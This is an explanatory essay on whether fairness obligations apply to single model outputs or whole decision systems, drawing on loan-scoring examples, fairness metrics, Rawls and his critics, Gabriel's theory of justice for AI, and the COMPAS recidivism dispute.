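# Should fairness obligations apply to each AI output or to the whole decision system?

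## What fairness can apply to: outputs, models, pipelines and institutions

Algorithmic fairness is the study of when decisions that rely on computer models treat people fairly. Banks use such models to predict who will repay a loan, employers use them to rank applicants, and welfare agencies use them to choose whose claims to investigate. The field took shape in the 2010s and draws on computer science, law and philosophy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* explains that its debates are about whether the use of a model is fair in the ordinary sense of the word, not a special one, and that people disagree about the ordinary sense too.

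They also disagree about whether fairness should apply to each answer a model gives, the model itself, the procedure around it, or the organisations and society in which it is used. The choice determines what an auditor has to examine and what a person with a complaint has to show.

### One refusal and six levels

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a $10,000 loan. A model estimates an 80 percent probability that she will repay. The bank requires at least 85 percent, so it sends her a refusal letter. She thinks the refusal is unfair, and she could be right for several different reasons.

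The first thing fairness can apply to is an *output*, which is one result that a model gives about one person or request, such as a score, a flag or an answer. A loan applicant's score could be wrong because the bank's file lists someone else's debt. It could also mislead in a way that is harder to fix. A score of 80 percent means that about eight in ten applicants like her repay, but it doesn't show whether she will. Even an accurate model misjudges some people, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts this as a complaint that a person can make without comparing herself to anyone.

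The fault could instead lie in the *model*, the trained program that turns data about a case into an output. A model that never receives anyone's race can still learn from postcodes, which correlate with race in a city with segregated housing. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives the example of a credit model that maximises profit while refusing creditworthy minority applicants, because its training data reflect redlining, the old practice of refusing to lend in whole neighbourhoods on racial grounds. The woman could not detect such a pattern from her own letter.

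The 85 percent minimum did not come from the model at all. It belongs to the *decision rule*, the step from output to action. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, derive the rule for a bank that wants only profit. Let p be the probability of repayment, α the bank's profit if the customer repays, β its loss if she defaults, and γ what the bank would earn by putting the money elsewhere. A loan brings in pα − (1 − p)β on average, and the bank lends when this exceeds γ, that is, when

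p > (β + γ) / (α + β).

With invented figures of α = $2,000, β = $8,000 and γ = $500, the threshold is 8,500/10,000, or 0.85. If the bank charges more interest, so that α rises to $4,500, the threshold drops to 8,500/12,500, or 0.68. The woman now gets her loan with the same score, provided the higher interest does not change her odds of repaying. Scantamburlo and colleagues conclude that "fair" properly describes the prediction and the decision rule together, since a system that is fair at one threshold may be unfair at another.

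The rule is part of a *pipeline*, the sequence of human and automated stages that leads to a final decision. Somebody chose which records the bank collects, and a loan officer may be able to override the score. In *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems*, Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) use bail hearings to show why the later stages matter. The maker of a risk tool may guarantee that racial disparity will stay below some figure at certain thresholds for low, medium and high risk. But judges follow the tool's recommendations only some of the time. If they depart from them more often for one group than for another, the disparity in their decisions may exceed that figure even if the tool meets the guarantee.

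The letter of refusal is part of a still larger *sociotechnical system*, which includes the model, the people and organisations that use it, their rules and appeals, and the people it affects. If the letter gives no reason and the bank hears no appeals, the woman has no way to find the misfiled debt. An explanation would let her catch the error. Some philosophers think the bank also owes her one as a matter of respect, so an unexplained refusal can wrong her even when the score is correct.

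Finally, fairness can apply to what the philosopher John Rawls called the *basic structure*, a society's major institutions taken as one scheme that distributes rights and advantages. Black Americans on average earn less and own less than white Americans, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this gap to show how accurate data can still raise a fairness problem. A bank that predicts repayment from accurate data on wealth and income may therefore score Black applicants lower on average, even without errors or data on race. If past discrimination produced the gap, the bank's refusals perpetuate it, and better data would not help.

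*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (Raman, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses a coarser division, with three levels: model, system and society. One of its examples is speech recognition, where models make more mistakes with speakers of African American Vernacular English. When a court relies on such a model for its transcripts, the mistakes enter the official record and can affect a ruling, so the unfairness probably can't be assigned to a single level.

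### Location and duty

Identifying where an unfairness lies does not settle who has to correct it. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young illustrates this in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003) with the case of Sandy, a single mother whose building is bought by a developer for conversion into condominiums. Flats near her job are scarce and expensive, and the wait for a housing subsidy is about two years. She spends her savings on a car so that she can live farther out, finds a small flat, and then learns that the landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit. She now faces homelessness, although nobody cheated her and the agent who helped her search made a special effort to help. Young attributes the injustice to the combined effect of what renters, buyers, lenders, developers and planners normally do.

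People usually assign responsibility to the agent whose action caused the harm, an approach Young calls the liability model. Sandy's case has no such agent, so people are inclined to call it misfortune. Young's alternative is the social connection model, in which everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to work to change it. *Responsibility and Global Justice* (Young 2005) applies this model to sweatshops. In the earlier lecture, each person's share of the responsibility depends on connection, power, privilege and interest.

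In the loan case, too, even if the inequality of wealth is unjust, it does not follow that the bank must lend to everyone the inequality has hurt, or that it may ignore the injustice. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the legal philosopher Deborah Hellman holds that a lender has a moral reason not to carry an earlier injustice into a new domain, but that other reasons can outweigh this one.

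People who did not build a model can likewise have duties when it is faulty. Scantamburlo and colleagues separate two roles that often sit in different departments or companies. The prediction-modeller must provide a meaningful and robust prediction, along with the information the decision-maker needs to address fairness. The decision-maker chooses which groups to consider, which fairness measure to apply and how much profit to give up for fairness. General-purpose models complicate this division because providers release them without knowing how they will be used. Raman and colleagues ask providers to study how design choices affect fairness later on and to disclose whom they supply. They ask deployers, who are closer to the users, to test for harm at each level.

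### Individual fairness

Individual fairness is the requirement that people who are similar in the relevant respects be treated similarly. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned it into a formula:

D(Mx, My) ≤ d(x, y).

Here x and y are two people, and d(x, y) is the distance between them, from 0 to 1, in the respects that matter for the task. The decision procedure M assigns each person a probability of each possible outcome, and D is the distance between two people's probabilities. That distance may not exceed d(x, y). For a yes-or-no loan decision, the simplest choice of D is the difference between two applicants' chances of approval. If d(x, y) is 0.05 and one applicant has a 90 percent chance of approval, the other must have at least an 85 percent chance.

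A sharp cut-off has trouble meeting this condition. Two nearly identical applicants might score 0.849 and 0.851. Bian and You (2025), in *Fairness Research For Machine Learning Should Integrate Societal Considerations*, give a version of the formula for scores, under which the two have received almost the same treatment. But the bank's minimum of 0.85 gives the first applicant no chance of a loan and makes the second certain to get one, which is the largest possible difference. Dwork and colleagues avoid this abrupt change by letting the procedure randomise, and they show that linear programming, a standard optimisation method, can find the fair procedure with the smallest loss to the lender.

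This requirement depends on d, the measure of how similar two people are. Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying access to such a measure is among the hardest parts of their framework. They expect a regulator to impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it, and they want it public and open to revision. If income counts towards the distance between two borrowers, the wealth gap enters the measure of similarity, and refusals that follow the gap can pass the test. So a requirement on pairs of people rests on a judgement about their society. They also describe their approach as "local" and accept that local solutions do not in general add up to a global one.

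### Group fairness and the error measures

Group fairness requires some statistic to be equal across groups. The simplest is the approval rate, and equal approval rates are called statistical parity or demographic parity. Other versions compare the model's error rates.

An auditor can show that the bank's refusal of the woman breached individual fairness by finding one similar applicant whom the bank treated very differently. The auditor cannot test her refusal alone for group fairness, which compares rates between groups. The bank could have refused her whether or not it turns away two groups at the same rate.

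A small example shows the main measures. Imagine a cruder model that gives only two scores, a 60 percent or a 10 percent risk of default, and a bank that refuses everyone with the higher score. A "positive" is a prediction of default, so it counts against the applicant. A hundred people apply from each of two groups. Suppose also that the bank could learn whether the applicants it refused would have defaulted, which a real lender usually cannot because they never received the loan.

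| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positives (refused, would default) | 30 | 12 |
| False positives (refused, would repay) | 20 | 8 |
| False negatives (approved, default) | 5 | 8 |
| True negatives (approved, repay) | 45 | 72 |

The *base rate*, the share of a group that truly has the predicted trait, is 35 percent in group A and 20 percent in group B. The other measures follow from the table:

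- The *false positive rate* is the share wrongly flagged among people without the trait. It is 20/65, or 31 percent, in group A and 8/80, or 10 percent, in group B.
- The *false discovery rate* is the share wrongly flagged among everyone flagged. It is 20/50 in group A and 8/20 in group B, 40 percent in both.
- The *false positive share* counts the wrongly flagged against the whole group: 20 percent in group A, 8 percent in group B.
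- *Calibration* holds when a given score means the same probability of the trait in every group. Among people with the higher score, 30 of 50 and 12 of 20 default, 60 percent each time. Among those with the lower score, 5 of 50 and 8 of 80 do, 10 percent each time. The model is calibrated.

Among applicants who would repay, those in group A are thus three times as likely to be refused as those in group B, although a given score is equally reliable evidence about both groups. When base rates differ between groups, no imperfect model can be calibrated and also have equal false positive and false negative rates across them. Even specialists mix up the denominators of these rates. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy at one point defines the false positive rate as a share of all the people flagged, which is the false discovery rate. Applying that definition to this table would show no disparity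 instead of a threefold one.

Equal group rates do not protect individuals. Dwork and colleagues describe a business that deals with the "wrong" members of a protected group, possibly to justify its prejudice. For example, a lender could approve the same share of each group but choose the applicants least likely to repay from the group it dislikes. Creditworthy members of that group would be denied loans, and the defaults would seem to confirm the lender's prejudice. Individual fairness, in turn, guarantees equal group rates only when the two groups have nearly the same distribution under the chosen measure of distance between individuals.

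### Procedure, outcome and two legal concepts

Procedural fairness concerns how somebody reaches a decision, including the reasons they may use and the chance they give the affected person to answer, while outcome fairness concerns who gets what. Selbst and colleagues illustrate the difference with an employer who fires a worker. Firing the worker because of race is illegal, but firing the same worker for another reason can be legal, even though the outcome is the same. The measures in the table all concern outcomes, so none of them shows that the woman had no appeal.

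US law makes a related distinction between disparate treatment, which means treating someone worse because of a protected trait such as race or sex, and disparate impact, which means a neutral practice burdens a protected group more and lacks sufficient justification. Under the four-fifths rule, a US employment guideline, a group's selection rate is evidence of adverse impact if it is below 80 percent of the rate for the group with the highest rate. By analogy, the bank in the table would fail this test because it approves 50 percent of group A and 80 percent of group B, a ratio of 62.5 percent. Computer scientists often define disparate impact by this ratio. Selbst and colleagues consider that a mistake, because in law the ratio is only the first step in the inquiry.

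### The main positions

Dwork and colleagues apply fairness to how a procedure treats each pair of people. The philosopher Brian Hedden applies it to the model's scores, and holds that calibration within groups is the only proposed statistical measure that fairness requires. In *On the Site of Predictive Justice*, Lazar and Stone (2023) call people minimalists if they would judge models by their performance and leave social costs to policy-makers, and maximalists if they would drop abstract criteria for algorithms and build just societies. Their own position, predictive justice, is that a model can be just only if nobody could improve its performance for systematically disadvantaged groups without a disproportionate decline for advantaged ones. They keep this requirement separate from those that apply to the decisions that follow.

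Scantamburlo and colleagues apply fairness to the decision system, meaning the prediction and the rule that acts on it. Selbst and colleagues hold that fairness belongs to social and legal systems such as employment and criminal justice, and that ascribing it to the tools inside them is an error of abstraction. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan would study and redesign whole "algorithmic bureaucracies", including their appeals and explanations. *What If Algorithmic Fairness Is a Category Error?* (Narayanan, 2025) treats statistical measures as, at best, diagnostics that might alert someone to a discriminatory system. Young takes the widest view, that justice primarily concerns how a society's institutions work together, and secondarily the actions of individuals and the policies of particular institutions, as contributions to that structure.

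## Rawls's basic structure and whether AI systems belong to it

Young's view builds on Rawls, who made the basic structure the primary subject of justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In *The Basic Structure as Subject* (1978), he defines it to include the constitution, the legally recognised forms of property, the organisation of the economy and the nature of the family. His wording varies slightly between his major works, as Young notes in *Taking the Basic Structure Seriously* (2006), but the core idea stays the same.

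Rawls looks for principles for this structure by asking what people would agree to if they did not know their own class, talents or ideas of a good life, and so could not tailor the principles to their own advantage. He argues that they would choose two. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of conscience and the protections of the rule of law. The second allows social and economic inequalities on two conditions. Positions must be open to all under fair equality of opportunity, so that people with similar talent and motivation have similar prospects whatever their family background. The inequalities must also benefit the least advantaged as much as possible, a requirement Rawls calls the difference principle.

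Rawls applies the difference principle to the laws on property, tax, banking and welfare taken together, not to each loan, so a bank does not violate it by refusing a poor applicant. He conceded in 1978 that his book had not sufficiently explained why he applied it this way.

### Why institutions come first

Rawls focuses on the basic structure partly because its effects are so deep. People are born into different social positions, and a society's institutions give some of these positions much better prospects than others. Nobody earns a starting place, so Rawls thinks merit cannot justify these inequalities. The institutions shape what people hope for as well as what they get.

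Rawls also argues that transactions can be fair one by one and still add up to unfair conditions. Suppose, in an invented game, that 1,024 people have $1,000 each. They pair off and toss a coin for everything they own, and the winners pair off again. Every bet is voluntary and honest and favours neither side. After ten rounds one person has $1,024,000 and the other 1,023 have nothing. An inspector who checked all 1,023 bets would find no fault, but the losers can no longer bargain with the winner over wages or rent on anything like equal terms, and their children will start with nothing.

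If a tax takes half of what everyone holds after each round and divides the proceeds equally, everyone receives $500 each time, so nobody ends a round with less than that. Nobody can gain more than $500 in a round either, so the richest player can have at most $6,000 after ten rounds. The players still bet as they please. Real markets are less harsh than the untaxed game, but Rawls expects them to drift in the same way as many separate agreements combine with luck and social trends. He calls the conditions that keep agreements fair over time *background justice*.

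The tax works without any player having to think about the distribution of wealth. Someone who buys a used car cannot calculate how the purchase will affect inequality in thirty years, and no sensible rule could require them to. Rawls therefore proposes a division of labour in which institutions correct the distribution through taxation, education and a social minimum, while individuals follow simpler rules, such as those against fraud and coercion, and are otherwise free to pursue their own ends. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls (1921—2002)* likewise explains that Rawls treats fair distribution as a background matter for constitutional and legal provisions.

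### Pure procedural justice

Rawls compares three ways a procedure can relate to a just result. In the first, which he calls perfect procedural justice, people know beforehand what a fair result is and have a procedure that guarantees it. For example, if several people want equal slices of a cake, they can let one person cut it and take the last piece. Rawls thinks perfect procedural justice is rare.

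A criminal trial is an example of imperfect procedural justice. The correct result is to convict the defendant only if he committed the crime, but no procedure always reaches it. A court can follow every rule and convict an innocent man. Rawls calls this an injustice even when nobody is at fault.

Pure procedural justice has no separate standard for the result. If people actually make a series of fair bets, whatever distribution of money results is fair. Nobody can defend a distribution by saying that fair bets could have produced it, because fair bets could have produced almost any distribution.

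Rawls wants the distribution of income and wealth to work like the coin-toss bets. If the basic structure is just and people follow its rules, the shares they end up with are also just, at least within a certain range. He thinks it is a mistake to require each change to be just when viewed in isolation. But the fairness of the procedure depends on background conditions. The coin-tossers began with equal sums, and people who begin with very unequal property and schooling cannot claim in the same way that their bargains are fair.

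This idea applies only to a limited extent to predictive models. A model that flags benefit claims for fraud resembles the trial, because whether a claimant cheated does not depend on the model. The agency cannot defend a false accusation by showing that it followed its procedure. A lottery for places at a popular school is much closer to pure procedural justice. Credit has elements of both, because the interest rate may have no correct value apart from a fair market, but a prediction that someone will default can be wrong.

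### Cohen's objection

The division of labour allows people to bargain for as much as they can get. In *Where the Action Is* (1997), the philosopher G. A. Cohen argues that such bargaining is incompatible with sincerely accepting the difference principle.

Suppose everyone earns $40,000. If hospitals pay surgeons $100,000, the surgeons will operate more, and the income of the poorest will rise to $45,000. The difference principle seems to permit the higher pay. But the surgeons could do the same extra work for $60,000, and the savings would raise the poorest to $50,000. Rawls assumes that citizens of a just society accept his principles. Surgeons who accept the difference principle can hardly tell the poorest that the $100,000 salary is necessary when it is necessary only because they refuse to do the extra work for less.

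Cohen concludes that a just society needs both just laws and an *ethos*, a set of shared attitudes that guides people's choices at work. He still allows people to pursue their own interests to a reasonable extent and to receive extra pay as compensation for unusually burdensome work.

A follower of Rawls can answer that the difference principle applies to the basic structure, so surgeons who bargain within just laws do nothing unjust. Cohen responds with a dilemma about what the basic structure includes.

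If the basic structure includes only institutions that the law enforces, such as property and taxation, the surgeons' choices fall outside it. But Rawls made the basic structure the primary subject of justice because of its profound effects, and customs that no law enforces can have equally profound effects. Cohen's main example is the family. A husband and wife may have the same legal rights while custom leaves the housework and childcare to her, which reduces her income and shapes what their daughters expect from life. Considering only the law is therefore arbitrary if the depth of an institution's effects is what matters.

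If the basic structure instead includes every institution with such effects, the family belongs to it. But a custom consists of what people regularly do. The unequal household persists because husbands and wives keep behaving as others expect, so nobody can call the custom unjust without also judging the behaviour. The same is true of a custom among surgeons of demanding whatever the market will pay. Rawls therefore has to choose between an arbitrary boundary and one that includes personal choices. Cohen adds that people who uphold an unjust custom do not always deserve much blame, since they may have grown up with it.

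### Murphy and Young on individual responsibility

In *Institutions and the Demands of Justice* (1998), the legal philosopher Liam Murphy rejects the separation between principles for institutions and principles for people. He calls Rawls's position dualism and his own monism. In a monistic theory, the same principles of justice apply to individuals and institutions, and the demands of justice exist even where there are no institutions (Hibbert, *Responsibility in Theories of Social Justice*).

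The difference matters most in an unjust society. Rawls holds that individuals have a duty to support just institutions and to help create them where they are missing. Suppose someone with $10,000 to spare lives under an unjust tax system. She could give the money to a campaign for tax reform that will almost certainly fail, or to ten poor families. Murphy sees no reason why she should favour the campaign if the purpose of justice is to improve people's lives. He accepts that institutions are usually the most effective means, because they coordinate many people and spread the cost, but he thinks this practical advantage gives them no special moral status. In his view, people have a duty of justice to act directly when that would do more good.

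Young agrees with Cohen and Murphy that ordinary conduct keeps unjust structures in place. But in *Responsibility for Justice*, published in 2011 after her death, she disagrees with Rawls about what the basic structure is. She argues that it is the whole society, viewed in terms of how everyone's actions combine, rather than a particular set of institutions. Unlike Murphy, she judges structures separately from individual conduct. In the case of Sandy, the single mother facing homelessness, judging only the letting agent's conduct would leave out the shortage of affordable housing, but the agent is not guilty of anything just because the housing market is unjust.

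Murphy's view could require Sandy's landlord to waive the deposit if that is the most effective thing he can do. Young's shared responsibility would also require him to work with others to change the housing policies that put tenants in Sandy's position. She thinks people meet this responsibility mainly through collective action, since no individual can change a structure alone.

### The Rawlsian replies

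The philosopher Andrew Williams gives the most developed answer to Cohen's dilemma in *Incentives, Inequality, and Publicity* (1998). He defines institutions by their *publicity*. A set of rules belongs to the basic structure only if people can know that the rules apply to them, what the rules require, and how far others comply. This definition relies on neither legal force nor depth of effect alone, so it offers an alternative to Cohen's two options.

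Tax law passes this test because a tax office can check what somebody owes and has paid. Cohen's ethos appears to fail it. Citizens could not decide whether a surgeon who asks for $100,000 is acting unjustly without knowing how exhausting she finds the work, what smaller salary she would accept and how much self-interest is reasonable, and even she may not know these things. People who cannot check whether others are doing their share have less reason to trust a scheme of cooperation or to make sacrifices for it.

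Cohen replied in *Rescuing Justice and Equality* (2008) that some injustices are hard to check. An employer may be biased against Black applicants in ways that nobody, including the employer, can detect, and that bias is still unjust. This is a strong objection to publicity as a limit on what can be unjust. It has less force against publicity as a condition on rules that a society asks everyone to follow and may enforce, which is the main role of Rawls's principles.

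In his later paper *Justice as Fairness: Political, Not Metaphysical*, Rawls gives a reply that also applies to Murphy. He describes his theory as a moral conception for a specific subject, the institutions of a modern constitutional democracy. Citizens of such a society disagree about religion and general moral doctrine, so he thinks that no general doctrine can provide a publicly accepted basis for its institutions. A single set of principles for both institutions and private life would depend on more of the matters on which citizens disagree. Murphy can answer that disagreement about a principle does not show that it is false, but this leaves open what a government should do when half its citizens reject the principle.

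### Gabriel's extension to AI

In *Toward a Theory of Justice for Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, applies Rawls's theory to algorithms. He notes that *A Theory of Justice* mentions technology only three times. He first claims that the basic structure is made up of sociotechnical systems. Modern welfare, for instance, depends on databases and scoring tools as well as laws and caseworkers. He then claims that AI now shapes many of these systems, including bail, parole, welfare, public housing, loans and insurance. A new tool in such a system can change who receives what, and people then adapt to it. A low credit score, for example, makes a loan more expensive, which makes default more likely.

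Gabriel takes two grounds from Rawls for applying principles of distributive justice to a practice. The practice may be necessary to maintain background justice, or it may have a profound and pervasive effect on people's life chances. Gabriel argues that both grounds apply to AI systems in welfare and credit. These systems use people's past choices to determine their future opportunities, so they can let inequality compound or help contain it. They also affect whether someone gets food, housing or medical care.

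If the argument succeeds, Rawls's principles have four consequences for such systems:

- Publicity requires a justification that citizens with different moral beliefs could accept, so the private aims of a company are not enough. Developers and deployers must test their systems in advance and explain the performance in non-technical language.
- The basic liberties require impartial administration, which rules out some forms of algorithmic discrimination. They may now also include a right to privacy.
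- Fair equality of opportunity requires more than ignoring race and sex when a decision is made. The system may have to counteract disadvantages that arose earlier.
- The difference principle requires a comparison with other possible designs. It is not enough that a system improves on the status quo if another would leave the worst-off better off still.

Gabriel does not think a government can satisfy the difference principle by letting companies build what they like and then redistributing the profits. Rawls counts the social bases of self-respect among the goods that institutions distribute, and a later payment may not restore them to someone a system has treated as a suspect.

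The argument is clearest when a system both has profound effects and is needed for background justice. Gabriel thinks search engines and recommendation systems probably have profound effects, because they affect what people believe and want, but it is unclear whether they are needed for background justice. He therefore leaves open whether principles of distributive justice apply to them. This caution is sensible given Cohen's dilemma. If profound effects were enough, the basic structure would include religion, friendship and popular music, and Rawls's division of labour would disappear.

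For AI systems outside the basic structure, Gabriel relies on weaker requirements. Rawls thought that principles of justice restrict all other activities, even those they do not govern directly. Gabriel infers that any public use of AI must be compatible with just institutions, and that the groups who build it have "duties of deployment" to support those institutions and not subvert them. He also considers requiring public justification for any technology with a large enough impact. He argues that regulating practices that can interfere with people's freedom protects that freedom, in response to the possible objection that this requirement would leave too little room for private experiment.

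### Three systems compared

A model that a state agency uses to choose which benefit claims to investigate belongs to the basic structure on nearly every definition. The law authorises the agency, which can stop payments and demand money back. Its decisions affect whether people can pay for food and rent. Rawls lists a guaranteed social minimum among the institutions that maintain background justice. Publicity is also achievable, because the agency can publish the rule for opening an investigation and auditors can rerun the model on old cases, which they cannot do with a caseworker's private hunches.

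The second system is a credit score that a private company sells to most of a country's lenders. The score has deep effects on people's lives because it influences where they can live and what they pay to borrow. Its legal status is harder to settle. According to *On Rawlsian Contractualism and the Private Law*, the conventional view is that private law, including the law of contracts between individuals, is not part of Rawls's basic structure. That view would also exclude the scoring company's contracts with lenders. Murphy reads Rawls differently, holding that contract and property law form a single structure with taxation and welfare, and that principles of justice should apply to that structure as a whole.

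Murphy's reading fits Rawls's 1978 definition better, because that definition includes forms of property and the organisation of the economy. It also explains why it matters how many lenders use the score. If only one in fifty used it, a person with a low score could go elsewhere, but when nearly all of them use it, she can avoid it no more easily than a tax. So there is a good case that the scoring system belongs to the basic structure, though it doesn't follow that each lender's decision does.

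In the third case, a firm with fifteen employees uses a filter that discards any CV with a career gap of more than two years. A rejected applicant can apply to many other firms, and background justice does not depend on this firm. Rawls warns that principles for the basic structure may not suit the rules of private associations. The filter falls outside the basic structure, although the firm must obey anti-discrimination law and must not undermine just institutions.

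But suppose that thousands of small firms adopt the same rule, either independently or by buying it from one supplier. People who left work to care for a child or a sick parent would then find most jobs closed to them, although no firm has much effect by itself. The coin-tossing game had the same feature. The pattern of hiring has now become a matter of background justice, and a law on the use of career gaps could correct it without requiring each firm to monitor the labour market.

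The owner of the small firm may know about the pattern before any such law exists. Under Rawls's theory, she has a duty to help bring about just arrangements, but the difference principle does not apply to her filter. Murphy would apply the same principles to her conduct and ask which action would be most effective, which may be switching the filter off. Young would expect her to join other employers in pressing for a change in hiring practices.

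The three cases also suggest that we should classify the practice in which someone uses a model, rather than the model's code, as inside or outside the basic structure. The same program could belong to the basic structure as part of a national benefits system and fall outside it when a small charity uses it to sort grant applications.

### Do principles for societies guide single decisions?

Computer scientists often cite Rawls in support of fairness measures. In *Developing a Philosophical Framework for Fair Machine Learning*, Michelson (2023) doubts that this is justified. Rawls's first principle concerns matters such as freedom of speech for a whole society. Michelson finds it unclear how this principle applies to the more specific problems raised by a tool that predicts reoffending, such as the higher incarceration rate of African Americans. He proposes identifying the area of social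 life first, then the harms that can arise there, and only then choosing a measure for a particular harm.

Buijsman (2023), in *Navigating Fairness Measures and Trade-Offs*, thinks Rawls can help more directly. Developers often cannot satisfy every fairness measure at once, and improving one may make a model less accurate. Buijsman proposes that they identify the most vulnerable group and prioritize the measure with the greatest impact on it. For example, equal loan approval rates may harm a poorer group if they lead to more loans that its members cannot repay. This gives developers a reason to choose one model over another, but it does not establish whether the bank should have approved a particular applicant's loan.

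Fair equality of opportunity shows what can go wrong when developers apply a principle directly to an automated system. The principle concerns the chance to develop one's talents from childhood onwards. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich point out in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity* (2021) that an automated system makes its decision too late to provide that chance. Researchers have reinterpreted the principle as a requirement on the decision itself. They assume that talent and motivation are equally distributed across groups and conclude that success rates should be equal too. An employer who follows this rule may do some good, but does not give applicants the schooling they missed.

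Rawls would accept a large part of Michelson's objection. In *The Basic Structure as Subject* he does not try to formulate first principles that apply equally to all subjects, and he replies to a criticism by the economist John Harsanyi that he never proposed the difference principle as a basis for morality. The objection is therefore strong against anyone who applies the difference principle to a single output. A standard for the model itself, such as Lazar and Stone's predictive justice, needs a separate argument. The objection is weaker against Gabriel, because he applies Rawls's principles to social practices and the systems within them.

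The principles can still bear on single decisions. Rawls describes a sequence in which people agree on principles, adopt a constitution, and then make laws in accordance with both. A caseworker handling a claim follows benefit regulations that lawmakers should have written with the difference principle in mind, rather than consulting the principle herself. If she or her software treats two claimants with identical circumstances differently, one of them can complain that the agency has not applied its rules impartially, which the basic liberties require. Gabriel cites the philosopher Tommie Shelby, who argues that Rawls's first principle condemns public institutions whose officials enforce the rules unevenly because of racial prejudice. Gabriel sees no reason to be more lenient with software that has inherited the prejudice.

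Michelson's other criticism, which is harder to answer, concerns Rawls's focus on a society in which everyone complies with just institutions. Michelson cites Sina Fazelpour and Zachary Lipton, who found that fairness research of this idealised kind can neglect historical injustices, gives too little practical guidance, and does not identify the responsibilities of present decision-makers. Rawls agreed that the problems of an unjust society are the urgent ones, but he thought that an account of a just society had to come first. In a city where lenders once refused whole Black neighbourhoods, we can use his principles to explain what was wrong with the old system of housing and credit, but not to work out how much of the damage a bank that opened last year must repair.

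### What institutions owe to each person

Gabriel's argument makes it plausible that a practice can be unjust even when every output is accurate, but it explains less fully who must do what about the injustice. Southwood and Goodin's *Two kinds of requirements of justice* (2024) identifies an ambiguity that helps explain why. "Justice requires that nobody lose their home because of poverty" may state a condition that a society must meet to be just, or a demand on someone, such as a housing agency. A society can fail to meet the condition before anyone has established whose duty it was to act.

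The difference principle does not fill this gap, as a hypothetical case shows. A benefits agency with 100,000 claimants, each entitled to $6,000 a year, must choose between two fraud models. Model A saves $3 million in administrative costs but wrongly stops 300 people's payments for a year. Model B saves $1 million and wrongly stops 100 people's payments for a year. The agency adds the savings to everyone's benefits, while the withheld payments go to the treasury.

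| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Savings per claimant | $30 | $10 |
| Wrongly withheld payments, averaged over all claimants | $18 | $6 |
| Average gain | $12 | $4 |

If the claimants are the worst-off group, model A does more for them on average, although it wrongly deprives 200 more people of a year's income. Rawls says to judge the basic structure from the standpoint of a representative person in a given position, and the representative claimant is $8 better off with model A.

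The people who lose their payments still have a complaint, and Rawls's theory can explain part of it. The benefit rules entitled them to the money, and Rawls holds that a distribution is just only if the scheme honours the claims people acquire under its rules. He also gives the basic liberties, which include the protections of the rule of law, priority over the difference principle. The agency therefore cannot justify keeping what it owes them by citing the average gain.

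It is less clear how many mistakes the agency may accept in advance, since every method of checking claims makes some. Rawls's comparison with the criminal trial suggests that the agency should look for the procedure most likely to reach the right result, consistent with its other aims, but it gives no acceptable error rate. Publicity is similarly limited. It supports publishing how the model works and why the agency uses it, but a claimant whose payments have stopped, like the refused loan applicant, also needs an explanation of the decision in her own case and a way to appeal.

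## COMPAS and the mathematics of incompatible fairness measures

Even if a public agency knew how many mistakes it could accept, it would still have to consider who bears them. This question was the subject of a public dispute in 2016 over COMPAS, a program that many American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Northpointe, a company since renamed Equivant, developed it.

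### The scores in Broward County

COMPAS uses 137 questions, which defendants answer or officials answer from criminal records. The questions include whether a parent ever went to prison and how many of the defendant's friends take illegal drugs. None is about race. The program turns the answers into scores from 1 to 10, where 1 to 4 counts as low risk, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. Broward County, Florida, used the scores mainly to decide whether to release defendants or hold them in jail before trial.

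In May 2016 the news organisation ProPublica reported that the scores were biased against Black defendants. Its article *Machine Bias* opens with Brisha Borden, a Black 18-year-old who took a child's bicycle and scooter with a friend, and Vernon Prater, a white 41-year-old who shoplifted tools. The goods were worth about $80 in each case. Borden had four juvenile misdemeanours, while Prater had convictions for armed robbery. She scored 8 and he scored 3. Two years later Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for breaking into a warehouse.

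This pair of cases is weak evidence of bias, because any imperfect tool misjudges some people. Borden can separately complain that Northpointe keeps its calculation secret, so neither she nor her lawyer could find out what had produced her score of 8.

The statistical case is stronger. As ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* explains, the reporters obtained the scores through a public records request and matched them with court and jail records. They treated any medium or high score as a flag, meaning a prediction that the person would reoffend, and they treated a new arrest within two years as reoffending. These are their counts for the Black and white defendants they could follow for that long, with percentages rounded:

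| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, new arrest | 1,369 | 505 |
| Flagged, no new arrest | 805 | 349 |
| Not flagged, new arrest | 532 | 461 |
| Not flagged, no new arrest | 990 | 1,139 |
| Base rate of new arrests | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Share of flags that were right | 63% | 59% |

Among people who were not rearrested, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged as higher risk. Among people who were rearrested, white defendants were much more likely to have a low score. They therefore had a higher false negative rate, which is the share of people with the trait whom the model misses.

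Northpointe replied that ProPublica had chosen the wrong measure. Flagged defendants in both groups were about equally likely to be arrested again, at 63 percent and 59 percent. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) quotes the company's researchers, who called the unequal error rates "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different score distributions. The two sides agreed on most of the figures but disagreed about which mattered.

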